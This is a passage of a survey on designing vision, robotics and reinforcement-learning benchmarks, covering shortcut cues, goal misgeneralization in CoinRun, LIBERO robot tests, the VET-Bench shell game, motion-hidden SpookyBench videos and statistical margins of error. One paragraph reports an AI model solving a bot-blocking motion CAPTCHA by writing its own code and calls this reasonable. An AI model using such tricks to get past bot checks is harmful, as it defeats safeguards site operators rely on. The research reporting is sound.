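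CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), became the standard example. It was built to test whether a trained agent could cope with levels it had not seen, so a program generates each level from a seed. The obstacles and enemies vary from level to level, but the agent always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the coin.

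In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To test whether the agents were aiming for the end wall, the researchers made it passable. The agents ran through it in all 114 cases, so they had apparently learned to keep moving right.

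The success rate alone can hide this, because an agent that runs right will bump into many coins on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that ignored the coin. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. More levels with the coin in its usual place would not have helped. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

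The amount of variation needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in random mazes, with the cheese always in the top right corner. The agents learned to go to the corner, and kept relying on it when the researchers spread the cheese over a larger region around it. They stopped only when that region was quite large.

Randomising the target's position also leaves its other features correlated. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line put in random places, so position was no longer a clue, but colour and shape still always went together. When offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agents chose the gem 89% of the time.

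### Robots that reach for the old place

Robot policies raise the same problem on a larger scale. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as to put the orange juice in the basket, and outputs movements for a robot arm. Many developers test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that people demonstrated each task 50 times with the objects in almost the same places. The standard test reuses nearly the same scenes, and *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90% largely to memorisation.

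Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of the test scenes at a time in *LIBERO-Plus*. The table shows the task completion rates for five of their ten models.

| Model | Original scenes | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Object layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 |
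| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 |

Some of the camera shifts are large, although Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest. The camera may be up to twice as far away, or far round the scene from its original position. A failure from such a viewpoint shows that the model depends on the original one, but not that it was replaying a memorised movement.

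The layout changes are a better test of memorisation. Fei and colleagues either added unfamiliar objects to the scene or moved the object the robot had to pick up. Several models, including π0 and UniVLA, coped well with the extra objects but did much worse when the target moved. They had apparently learned the target's position better than its appearance.

The camera test also has a gap, because LIBERO-Plus moves the main camera but not the second camera that many robots carry on the wrist. OpenVLA-OFT scores 59.7% on this test in the version that uses the wrist camera and 16.8% in the version that doesn't. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models that had a wrist camera still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore hides the wrist view in its experiments, calling it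 an "unperturbed visual shortcut".

Overall scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen, but some of the original weaknesses remain. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that completes 87.8% of the tasks overall, but 60.9% with the camera moved and 58.4% with the layout changed. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes another that ranked fourth of fourteen overall but completed 9.8% of the tasks with the camera moved.

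LIBERO-PRO has a harsher position test, which swaps the requested object with another one. A robot that goes to the old place will pick up the wrong object. A model described in *Beyond Which* (2026) scores 98.9% on LIBERO, 88.2% on LIBERO-Plus and 62.2% on LIBERO-PRO overall. The LIBERO-PRO average can mislead because it includes tests that leave the layout and the task unchanged. Singh and Kanjilal note that OpenVLA, an older model, averages 52% on LIBERO-PRO without solving any of the tests that move objects or change the task.

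In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where the gripper first closed after such a swap. Five of the six models almost always closed it where the object had been. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Some of those may have been luck, because the object had sometimes moved to a spot where another training task had its target. Excluding these cases leaves 29.

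Either the scene or the instruction could have sent the models to the old place. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene and asked for a different object in it. Three models ignored the instruction and went where the scene's usual task would have sent them. The three π models mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, so they used the instruction to retrieve a location rather than to search for the object.

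Zhang and colleagues then blocked, one at a time, the two routes by which an instruction can affect movement in π0.5. The network can use the words to find the object in the image, or pass them directly to the part that plans the movement. Blocking the route through the image cut the 29 successes to zero, while blocking the direct route raised them to 64. So π0.5 could locate the moved object to some extent, but a learned link between name and place usually overrode this. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot reached the object 199 times out of 200. Both routes direct the robot to the same place in those scenes, so success there doesn't show which route the network used.

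A robot controller that comes close to replaying its demonstrations may still score well on altered scenes. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built a controller with no trained policy. It stores about 137,000 moments from the demonstrations, repeatedly looks up the 13 most similar to the present one, and blends the movements that followed them. It completed 91.7% of LIBERO tasks. On 420 altered scenes from LIBERO-Plus it completed 82.4%, outperforming seven of the nine trained models they compared it with.

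The lookup's success shows that blending old movements is enough to score around 80% on those scenes. The lookup still uses vision, since it keeps comparing the current camera images with the stored ones. This doesn't prove that the trained models work the same way, although Grachev and colleagues found that the models' movements stay close to the demonstrated ones.

Randomising the training scenes can remove the correlation between an object and its position. Singh and Kanjilal moved and rotated the objects at random, adapted the demonstrated movements to the new positions, and kept only those that still succeeded in simulation. A policy trained on the resulting 132,610 examples averaged 55% on LIBERO-PRO's position and task tests, compared with 11% for π0.5, the best earlier model on the public leaderboard. The true gap is probably smaller, because π0.5 did better on the task tests when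 another group gave it the same instructions that Singh and Kanjilal used.

Their policy receives a list of object positions along with the images. When they shuffled the positions in this list, its success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so it was acting on the positions it received. However, they had not varied colours or textures, and the policy did worst on long tasks in which the objects looked different.

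More varied training does not fix every weakness. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied examples from their own generator. Its success rate on tests with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but on tests with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

### Balancing as a procedure

Designers can look for such shortcuts before they release a test. The work on CATER-h suggests a loop with four steps:

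1. List the cues that might give the answer away. Include quantities that exist only once the simulation has run, such as the time of the last sighting, and partial inputs, such as the last frame or the wrist camera.
2. For each cue, fit a simple predictor that receives nothing else. Measure its accuracy on scenes that were not used to fit it, and compare this with guessing.
3. Where the predictor does clearly better than guessing, change the scenes. Either generate many and keep equal numbers for each value of the variable behind the cue, or choose the value first and generate a scene to match.
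4. Test all the cues again, including those that passed before.

The second step calls for a predictor because simple correlations can miss the problem. In most CATER videos, the last frame shows which square the snitch is in, and a predictor given that frame will learn to use it. A designer who checked only whether the time of the last sighting correlates with the square would miss this, because the two are probably almost unrelated.

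Discarding scenes until every value of the variable is equally common can be wasteful. If the variable has K possible values and the rarest occurs in a share p of the scenes, at most a share K × p can be kept. With 13 possible times, the rarest of which occurs in 1% of videos, a designer would have to discard 87% of the videos. Choosing the time first avoids this waste, but the program must then be able to build a scene around the chosen time.

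In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) automate a similar loop for questions about images and videos. Their cues are in the wording of the questions and answers, but the method would work equally well with the scene variables that a generator records. They split the test into five parts, fit a predictor to four of them without showing it any images, and score the questions in the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every question a score for how easily a model could answer it without seeing the image or video. The program then removes the most easily answered questions in batches, rescoring the rest after each batch because removing questions can create new patterns.

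Brown and colleagues tried the idea on VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and numbers of objects in videos of rooms. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". A video model trained on similar questions scored 57.1% with the videos and 44.7% without them. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the test using filters written by hand for each type of question. The model then scored 48.7% with the videos and 32.0% without, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, which shows that the choice of questions made the difference. The automatic loop widened the gap less than the hand-written filters did, to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

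Balancing one property of a test can unbalance another. The same filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the filtered version as a separate test instead of replacing the original.

Cues can also work in combination, as in the example of the stars and moons. A thorough designer would balance pairs of variables too, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 13 possible times and 36 squares, there are 468 combinations, and CATER-h's 7,080 videos would supply only about 15 for each.

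The loop can remove only the cues that someone has listed, but an unexpected score can reveal a missing one. Balancing the last sighting should have reduced the score of a model that reads only the last frame to about 10%. Its unexplained score of 41.8% led Zhou and colleagues to identify the cones as another cue. Another round of the loop would add more cones. If every video ended with six uncovered cones, guessing among them would find a covered snitch only one time in six.

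## Can a test be built so that appearance gives nothing away?

Adding cones to CATER would make guessing harder, but its objects would still differ in size, colour and shape, so a model could recognise many of them without following them. A designer can also make all the objects identical instead of varying their appearance, so that a model has to work out where the target went.

Liu and Lee (2026) built such a test, VET-Bench, in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* It has 100 rendered videos and tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about images or video. In half of the videos, a ball goes under one of three identical cups, and the cups then swap places. In the other half, the queen of hearts is turned face down beside two other cards, and the three cards then swap places. Each video lasts about 12 seconds, with two seconds to show the target and two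 for each of five swaps. The model must then say whether the target is on the left, in the middle or on the right.

The program can vary the colours, materials, textures, lighting and camera position, as well as the number of objects and swaps. None of this helps a model tell one cup from another, because all the cups in a video look the same.

The test can also be designed so that the starting position doesn't help. If the program picks each pair of the three cups equally often, the first swap leaves the ball in place one time in three and otherwise moves it to either of the other two places with equal probability. The ball is then equally likely to be in any of the three places, so a model that uses only the starting position will score 33%. With two cups, the number of swaps has to vary, because exactly five swaps, for example, always leave the ball on the other side.

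### When identical objects can be followed

If the cups moved too far between frames, nobody could tell which was which. Liu and Lee therefore require that

2d < Δ,

where d is the furthest any object moves from one frame to the next, and Δ is the smallest distance between any two objects in a frame.

Suppose the cups are always at least 10 cm apart and never move more than 4 cm between frames, so that 2d is 8 cm. Each cup's new position is within 4 cm of its old one. Every other cup started at least 10 cm from that old position and moved at most 4 cm, so it is still at least 6 cm away. The cup nearest to the old position is therefore always the one that was there before.

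Now suppose the cups can move 8 cm between frames. Two cups 10 cm apart could next appear midway between their old places, one 5 cm in front of the line joining those places and the other 5 cm behind it. Each cup would be about 7 cm from both old places, so nothing in the two frames would show which was which.

Liu and Lee say that one frame per second is enough because it gives at least two frames per swap, but their own condition requires at least three steps per swap, and more if the cups take a curved path. A cup that changes places in two steps must cover at least half the distance in one of them, so 2d is at least the gap between the two places, and Δ can't be larger than that gap.

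One frame per second could still be enough for a different reason. Halfway through a swap, only the two cups being swapped are out of place. Liu and Lee describe no feints, where two cups start to move and then return, so a model that assumes every move is a full swap can tell from one frame which pair is changing places. Five well-chosen frames, plus one that shows the ball, would then be enough for it to find the ball. Liu and Lee write that no single frame reveals the swap, but this seems to hold only for a viewer who doesn't know that every move is completed. Adding feints would block this shortcut.

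### Filmed cup games

The idea for VET-Bench came from an audit of the Perception Test, a benchmark of real recordings. Its 3,525 test videos include 189 clips of people playing cup games. Liu and Lee found that some cups were transparent or looked different from the others, and that a few clips ended with someone lifting the cups. They removed the clips with these cues, which left 107. Of these, 65 show three cups and at least one swap. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 36% of the 107 correctly and 31% of the 65, where guessing would give 33%.

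Liu and Lee contrast this with a score of 80% on "the full dataset", which can't mean the 189 cup clips with one question each. Gemini got 39 of the 107 remaining clips right, so even if it had answered all 82 removed clips correctly, it would have scored 121 out of 189, or 64%. The 80% may cover other tasks in the Perception Test, so the fall from 80% to 31% doesn't measure how much the cues helped.

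The scores on the remaining clips are still informative. The other four models that Liu and Lee list scored between 34% and 42% on the 65 clips. With so few clips, a model that only guesses will usually land somewhere between 22% and 45%.

The filmed games also test more than tracking. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, explain that the correct answers count positions from the left as seen by the person moving the cups. That person faces the camera in 73 of the 107 clips, so a model that follows the ball perfectly can still confuse left and right.

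### Arrows that name the swap

A designer can hide the target and still reveal how it moves. *VideoReasonBench* (2025) includes a task in which cups on a grid hide coins and swap places in pairs. Liu and Lee point out that red arrows drawn on the frames show which cups are swapping.

The arrows bring back a single-frame cue. If an arrow joins the first and third cups, a model can note "swap 1 and 3" without seeing anything move. It still has to remember where the coins are and apply the swaps in order, but it could do that from a written list. *MET-Bench* (2025) has a shell game that gives each swap either as a still image or as a line of text.

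Liu and Lee note that Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 56% on VideoReasonBench but is near chance on VET-Bench. The comparison is loose, because VideoReasonBench also includes sliding tiles, file paths and other tasks. The gap is consistent with a model that can apply a list of swaps but can't work out the list from the video.

### The first results

Liu and Lee tested 16 models on VET-Bench in March 2026, and all scored close to 33%. Most were almost perfect when the cups stayed still, but their scores fell sharply after a single swap. A model that used only the starting position and not the motion would show the same pattern. With only two cups, the models scored about 50%, which is still no better than guessing.

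The written answers suggest several causes. Some models only named a cup. Others wrote that the cups had returned to their original positions, an easy mistake when three identical cups stand in the same row at the beginning and the end. Gemini 3 Pro often listed the swaps and followed its list correctly, but some of those swaps had not happened. In videos without swaps, it sometimes invented a series of them. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the start instead of the end, it almost always answered correctly.

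A shortage of frames doesn't explain why the open models, whose weights anyone can download, failed. When Yang and colleagues later gave open models up to eight frames per second, they still scored between 22% and 40%. Too few frames might have affected Gemini 3 Pro, whose score Yang and colleagues took from the original test.

Liu and Lee also found a way to make an existing model pass. Molmo2, an open model, can write out an object's coordinates every half second when told to track it, but when asked where the queen is at the end, it gives a position without writing out the coordinates first. Liu and Lee trained it on 300 short texts, each an invented list of coordinates followed by the answer that matched the last one. Training took three minutes on one graphics processor and used no videos. The trained model wrote out the target's path before answering, and its accuracy rose from near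 chance to 91%.

Molmo2 must already have been able to see motion, since the 300 texts can't have taught it to. Training on them taught it to use that skill and to translate the final coordinate into "left", "middle" or "right". Most of its remaining mistakes were tracking errors, in which the written path suddenly jumped from one cup to another.

### What the complexity proof shows

Liu and Lee also ask whether the task is hard for these models in principle. Given a video of k identical objects that obeys the continuity condition, the problem is to decide whether every object ends up where it started. They prove that this problem is NC¹-complete for any fixed k of five or more.

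NC¹ is a class of problems that a circuit can solve with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Tracking belongs to it because the continuity condition gives exactly one reordering of the objects for each step between frames, and a circuit can combine these reorderings in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Doubling the length of the video therefore adds only one more round.

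"Complete" means the problem is also as hard as any other in the class. Liu and Lee show this by turning any list of swaps between neighbours in a row of five objects into a video. Deciding whether such a list restores the original order is known to be NC¹-complete, and a method that could track the objects in the video would also solve that problem.

Earlier work showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth doesn't grow with the input. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no such transformer can track five or more identical objects through videos of every length when it has to answer immediately. A transformer can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, as the retrained Molmo2 does, because each word it writes lets it do another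 round of computation.

The proof doesn't explain the scores on VET-Bench, which uses three objects and only five swaps. With two objects, the question is whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which is within TC⁰, and the models failed at that as well.

A likelier explanation is that the task is hard to learn. Liu and Lee trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 500 cup videos labelled with only the final answer. After 60 passes through the videos, it did no better than chance, even on the videos it had trained on. They compare this to learning whether a long list contains an odd or even number of ones. You can tell almost nothing about the answer from any single entry, so a model that learns by small corrections has little to guide its first corrections.

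### Scores in late 2026

By October 2026, the best closed models had solved VET-Bench. The table gives the percentages of correct answers reported by Yang and colleagues, who ran the OpenAI and Molmo2 models themselves.

| Model | Cups | Cards | 65 filmed cup games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.0 | 40.0 | 30.8 |
| Molmo2 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 30.8 |
| Molmo2, trained to write out paths | 92.0 | 90.0 | 38.5 |
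| GPT-5.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 72.3 |
| GPT-6.1 | 100 | 100 | 90.8 |

The videos were public before OpenAI trained GPT-6.1, so Yang and colleagues checked whether the model had memorised the answers. They rendered 56 new card videos with Liu and Lee's program, and GPT-6.1 got all of them right. They also mirrored 103 of the filmed games, which changes many of the answers. GPT-6.1 scored 91.3% on the mirrored clips and 92.2% on the originals, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its results.

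Both OpenAI models reason in words before they answer, so the complexity result would not rule out their success even in longer games with more objects. GPT-6.1 needs little of this reasoning, averaging 125 tokens (pieces of words) per filmed game, compared with 2,740 for GPT-5.5.

A perfect score on the rendered games doesn't show how GPT-6.1 tracks the cups. It might follow each cup from frame to frame, or it might identify which two cups are out of place halfway through each swap. Some tasks in *Video-MME-Logical* (2026), a later benchmark with its own cup and card shuffles, require the model to list every swap in order. This makes guessing almost useless, since five swaps among three cups allow 243 sequences. But these tasks wouldn't distinguish the two methods either, because both produce the correct list.

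### Hiding the object in moving noise

VET-Bench hides which cup is which, but every frame still shows three cups. SpookyBench, described in *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), hides even the objects' outlines. Each of its 451 videos looks like television static when paused, and a word, an object or a moving scene appears only when it plays.

To hide a word, the program makes two sheets of random black and white dots, N₁ and N₂. It shows the first inside the outline of the letters and the second everywhere else, and slides them in opposite directions. At time t, the pixel at position (x, y) is

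- N₁(x, y + vt) inside the letters
- N₂(x, y − vt) outside them

where v is the speed, and dots that leave one edge come back at the other. People see dots that move together as one thing, so the letters stand out.

If each dot is one pixel, every pixel in a frame is white with the same probability inside and outside the letters. A single frame then carries no information about the word, so none of its features can be a shortcut under the definition given earlier. Some of the videos use blocks of up to three pixels. The blocks in the two sliding patterns can then become misaligned, which might in principle reveal the outline of the letters in a still frame.

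A program can recover the word from just two frames close together in time by checking whether each small patch of the first reappears slightly higher or lower in the second. If too much time passes between frames, the dots move too far to match, for much the same reason that the cups in the earlier example became impossible to tell apart.

Six people identified 98% of the hidden contents. In a smaller test at reduced frame rates, people scored 95.6% at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10, and zero at one. Every model that Upadhyay and colleagues tested scored zero, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four of the models were tested at rates from one to 30 frames per second and scored zero throughout. The models had to name what they saw without a list of options, so guessing would also score about zero.

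Upadhyay and colleagues then used a standard program to calculate the motion between frames and drew its boundaries on the pictures. GPT-4o's score rose from zero to 59.1%, and the score of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, rose to 51.5%. The videos therefore contain the information, and the models can use some of it once it appears as a shape in a still picture. Even then, neither model got more than 4% of the moving scenes right.

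They conclude that the models' architecture prevents them from extracting the motion, mainly because two models still scored zero after training on 400 of the videos. But 400 videos is very little for learning a new kind of perception, so the failure could also be due to a lack of suitable training.

The newest models in their results date from 2025. The closest later evidence comes from *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same principle in a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The CAPTCHA hides text, rotating objects or human actions among moving dots and offers six possible answers. People chose correctly 99.6% of the time. The best of the AI agents tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 16.8%, about the same as guessing.

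Those agents worked from screenshots of a web page, so they may have seen only occasional stills. A person who saw the dots that way would fail too. The result shows that the puzzle stops agents of this kind, but it is weaker evidence about how well the underlying models would see the motion in a full video.

An agent that can run code can instead calculate the motion and turn it into a picture. Users who gave GPT-5.6 a recording of similar text reported that it did this without being told to, and read the message. This is a reasonable solution, but anyone building a benchmark to measure perception would have to decide whether to allow it.

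### The price of isolating one skill

When a test requires only one skill, it is easier to find out why a model fails. Yang and colleagues used VET-Bench to do this with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that scored 28% on the cup videos. The researchers had a separate tracking program follow and number the cups, and asked the model only which numbered cup the ball was under just after it was hidden. Combining the model's answer with the tracker's record gave the right final position in all 50 videos. When they showed the model the same numbered cups but asked where the ball was at the end, the score fell back to 28%. The model could see which cup the ball went under, but it couldn't keep track of that cup afterwards, even when the cup was numbered.

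A diagnosis like this is much harder with ordinary footage, where a model can often recognise an object by its appearance. Designers who use such footage have to check for shortcuts afterwards, as *TimeBlind* (2026) does by removing or shuffling frames.

The drawback is that few ordinary scenes resemble a shell game. Yang and colleagues mention rows of identical laboratory tubes as a practical case, but they know of only one real-video benchmark in which a hidden object moves among containers that look alike, the cup games in the Perception Test. Objects in most scenes look different, so tracking them by appearance is sensible. A model that fails VET-Bench might therefore still be good at following a red mug across a crowded kitchen table.

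Passing the test also doesn't guarantee much outside it. The version of Molmo2 that writes out paths scored at least 90% on both rendered games but only 38.5% on the 65 filmed ones. GPT-6.1 made no mistakes on VET-Bench but correctly answered only 52.5% of the questions in TOC-Bench, where guessing gives about 30%. TOC-Bench uses real videos, and its questions cover things like how often an object disappears from view or whether it comes back. Almost none require telling identical objects apart.

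## How much should be randomised, and what does it cost?

VET-Bench makes its objects identical, but most designers vary as much as the program allows, since each new source of variation may block another shortcut. The variation also makes scores harder to interpret, and past a certain point extra videos add almost no information.

### Easy scenes and hard scenes

Some random scenes are harder than others, so a model can give an impossible event in an easy scene a higher plausibility score than an ordinary event in a hard one. This can raise the absolute error, but not the relative error, which is calculated within matched sets.

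Suppose a model gives these scores, out of 100, to the videos in three matched sets:

| Matched set | Both possible videos | Both impossible videos |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 80 |
| Medium | 70 | 60 |
| Hard | 50 | 40 |

The violation lowers the score by 10 points in every set, so the relative error is zero. The absolute error compares each possible video with the impossible videos from all the sets. The model gets three of the nine combinations in the table wrong, because the hard possible video scores below the easy and medium impossible ones, and the medium possible video scores below the easy impossible one. The absolute error is 3/9, or 0.33, even though every violation lowered the score. With N sets spaced in the same way, it would be (N − 1)/(2N), which is 0.49 for 50 sets.

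Real scores would overlap less neatly. If they vary between scenes in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a violation always lowers them by δ, then

L_A = 1 − Φ(δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The absolute error is 0.24 when σ equals δ, 0.36 when σ is twice δ, and 0.44 when it is five times δ. The relative error stays at zero throughout. A designer who adds more varied scenes can thus make a model's absolute score worse without the model getting any worse at detecting violations.

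IntPhys shows a gap of this kind between relative and absolute error. The long-term encoder-decoder has relative errors of 0.07 on visible permanence events and 0.11 on visible changes of shape, but its absolute errors are 0.37 and 0.43. Riochet and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in complexity between the sets. Under the bell-curve assumption, an absolute error of 0.37 would mean that scores vary between scenes about twice as much as a violation changes them.

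In most uses of a vision model, videos don't come with matched partners. For single videos, the largest prediction error works better than the average, and Bordes and colleagues explain that it is less affected by a scene's normal level of error. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions per video, with a normal error of 1.0 in an easy scene and 1.3 in a hard one. If a violation in the easy scene adds 2.0 to the error of five predictions, that video's average error is 1.1, still below the 1.3 of a hard scene with no violation. Its largest error is 3.0, well above 1.3.

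This works only if the violation causes the largest error. In one simple scene that Bordes and colleagues examined, V-JEPA's error rose when a ball rolled into view and sped up, but it was no higher when the ball failed to reappear than when it came back.

As a compromise, a fixed grid like the one in IntPhys also lets researchers calculate the absolute error separately for each scenario, so that scenes with one still object are never compared with scenes of three moving ones.

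### Finding the cause of a failure

If a program changes the object, background, camera and lighting at once, a single wrong answer doesn't show which change caused it. *PUG* (2023), a collection of images that Bordes and others made with Unreal Engine, contains two solutions.

PUG: Animals contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. Every image therefore has counterparts that differ only in the background. If a model recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the background must have caused the failure.

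PUG: ImageNet instead changes one factor at a time from a default scene. It has 724 objects, 64 backgrounds, seven sizes, nine textures, seven light levels, and 18 orientations each for the camera and the object. Every combination of these would require about 6.6 billion images. Rendering them would take more than three years at the reported speed of about one second per image on each of 64 graphics processors. Changing one factor at a time requires 122 images per object, or 88,328 in all.

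ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, got 81.5% of ImageNet's ordinary photographs right. On the rendered images, it scored 35.7% when the size varied, 29.5% when the background varied, 27.0% when the texture varied and 13.6% when the light varied. All 11 models tested did worst when the light varied. Testing people on the same images would show whether some were simply too dark.

Changing one factor at a time can miss failures that need two changes together. A model might recognise a dark object on a light floor and a light object on a dark floor, but lose a dark object on a dark floor. If a is the accuracy on the default scene, b and c the accuracies after each single change, and d the accuracy after both, then the extra effect of the combination is

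d − b − c + a.

Without scenes that combine the changes, d is unknown.

Joint randomisation can also show which factors matter, provided that the program draws them independently and the designers publish the values. One can then compare accuracy on all the small objects with accuracy on all the large ones, because the other factors roughly average out. This gives more precise comparisons than changing one factor at a time with the same number of images. In a test with 1,000 unrelated images, five factors with two values each, and an accuracy near 50%, changing one factor at a time splits the images into six groups of about 167 (a baseline and one for each factor). The difference between two groups then has a margin of error of about 11 points. With joint randomisation, each factor splits all 1,000 images into two groups of about 500, and the margin is about 6 points.

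A designer can also limit each scene to one concept. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier tests for mixing several physical laws in one video. WorldBench tests video generators, which receive the beginning of a video and produce the rest. The researchers build each scenario by hand around one concept, such as object permanence or support, then render 25 videos of it with random objects, materials and positions. The score measures how closely the objects' outlines in the generated video overlap with those in the simulated one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

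Even with one concept per scenario, scores within a concept vary a lot. One version of Cosmos, a generator from Nvidia, scored 0.73 on an object permanence scenario with columns and 0.20 on another with two bouncing balls. A generator might keep both balls in the scene but get a bounce slightly wrong, so that the predicted and actual outlines barely overlap. The low score could therefore come from poor prediction of collisions as well as a failure of object permanence.

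WorldBench restricts variation further when it measures physical constants. To estimate gravity from a film, Upadhyay and colleagues keep the falling object at a fixed distance from the camera and put a checkerboard behind it for scale. On real footage of dropped objects, this method gives 9.78 metres per second squared, close to the true 9.81. A freely moving camera would make the test more varied, but it would be harder to separate the generator's errors from measurement errors.

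### Many renderings of few designs

A program can render a thousand versions of one design almost as easily as ten, but the extra versions may add little information. If a model can't follow a ball behind a rotating cup, it will probably fail in most versions of that scene, whatever the colour of the ball.

Statisticians measure this with the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Here m is the number of videos per design, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two videos of the same design. Dividing the total number of videos by D gives the number of independent videos that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0, every video counts in full. If ρ is 1, all the videos of a design together count as one.

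For a score p on N videos, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(D × p(1 − p)/N).

V-JEPA 2, a successor to V-JEPA, scored 57.5% on the main part of IntPhys 2, which has 253 scenes with four videos each. It scored 56.4% on a further 86 scenes, whose answers Bordes and colleagues keep private. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Score | Margin if all videos are independent | Margin if the four always stand or fall together |
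|---|---|---|---|
| 253 scenes, 1,012 videos | 57.5% | ±3.0 points | ±6.1 points |
| 86 scenes, 344 videos | 56.4% | ±5.2 points | ±10.5 points |

The wider margin for the 86 scenes runs from about 46% to 67%, which includes chance.

The narrower margins are probably too small, because V-JEPA 2's scores seem to be based on pairs of videos, matching 291 correct pairs out of 506 and 97 out of 172. If the pairs are independent, the margins are 4.3 and 7.4 points, and the range for the 86 scenes already includes chance. The result on the 253 scenes is more convincing, but Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run, which tends to raise the score by luck. They ran the private scenes only once.

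Matching can also make ρ negative. A model that labels every video "possible" gets exactly two out of four right in every set, so its score is always 50%, with no sampling error. Here ρ is −1/3 and D is zero. Calculating ρ from a model's actual answers is better than assuming a value.

The scenes may also be related. In IntPhys 2, 720 of the 1,012 videos come from eight staged tasks, such as a cup that rotates to hide an object or a hot-air balloon that passes in front of it. These videos form 180 sets of four, or about 22 sets per task. Even a correlation of 0.05 between the results of sets from the same task would give a design effect of about 2.1, in addition to the effect of any correlation within sets.

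Bordes and colleagues kept the benchmark small partly for this reason. They designed the tasks by hand and could automatically vary the objects but not the structure of the scenes, so they expected more renderings to be mostly repetitive.

Text benchmarks made from templates show how large the effect can be. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school maths problems that a program varies by changing details such as names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions per rule, and the average correlation between questions from the same rule is 0.90. The resulting design effect of about 40 widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points,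 so the benchmark's three leading models are statistically indistinguishable.

Adding more variants of one design doesn't solve the problem, because their results are correlated. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that repeated answers to one question, however many, are worth no more than 1/ρ independent observations, where ρ is the correlation between the answers. The same formula applies to renderings, so at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand renderings of one design are worth less than two independent videos.

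The remedy is to make more designs, but designs take people's time while renderings take only computing time. If a new design costs C times as much as one more rendering, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

m = √(C × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

renderings per design. With C at 100, this means about 30 renderings if ρ is 0.1, ten if it is 0.5, and three if it is 0.9. A small pilot can supply ρ. Qiu used 15 questions to predict how much the standard deviation would grow when the other problems came from fewer templates, and the prediction was 3.49 times, compared with a measured 3.52.

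An existing test can at least report a realistic margin of error. The software library *evalci* (2026) estimates it by repeatedly drawing whole groups of related items at random, rather than single items, and recording how much the score changes. With few groups, even corrected margins can be too narrow. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that includes the groups explicitly.

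Which videos belong in one group depends on what researchers want to conclude. If they want to know how well a model does on the 18 scenarios of IntPhys, each matched set can count as a separate observation, because the scenarios are fixed. If they want to draw conclusions about object permanence in general, the 18 scenarios are a small sample of the ways an object can disappear, and rendering each one 200 times doesn't make that sample any larger.

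### Right once, wrong the next time

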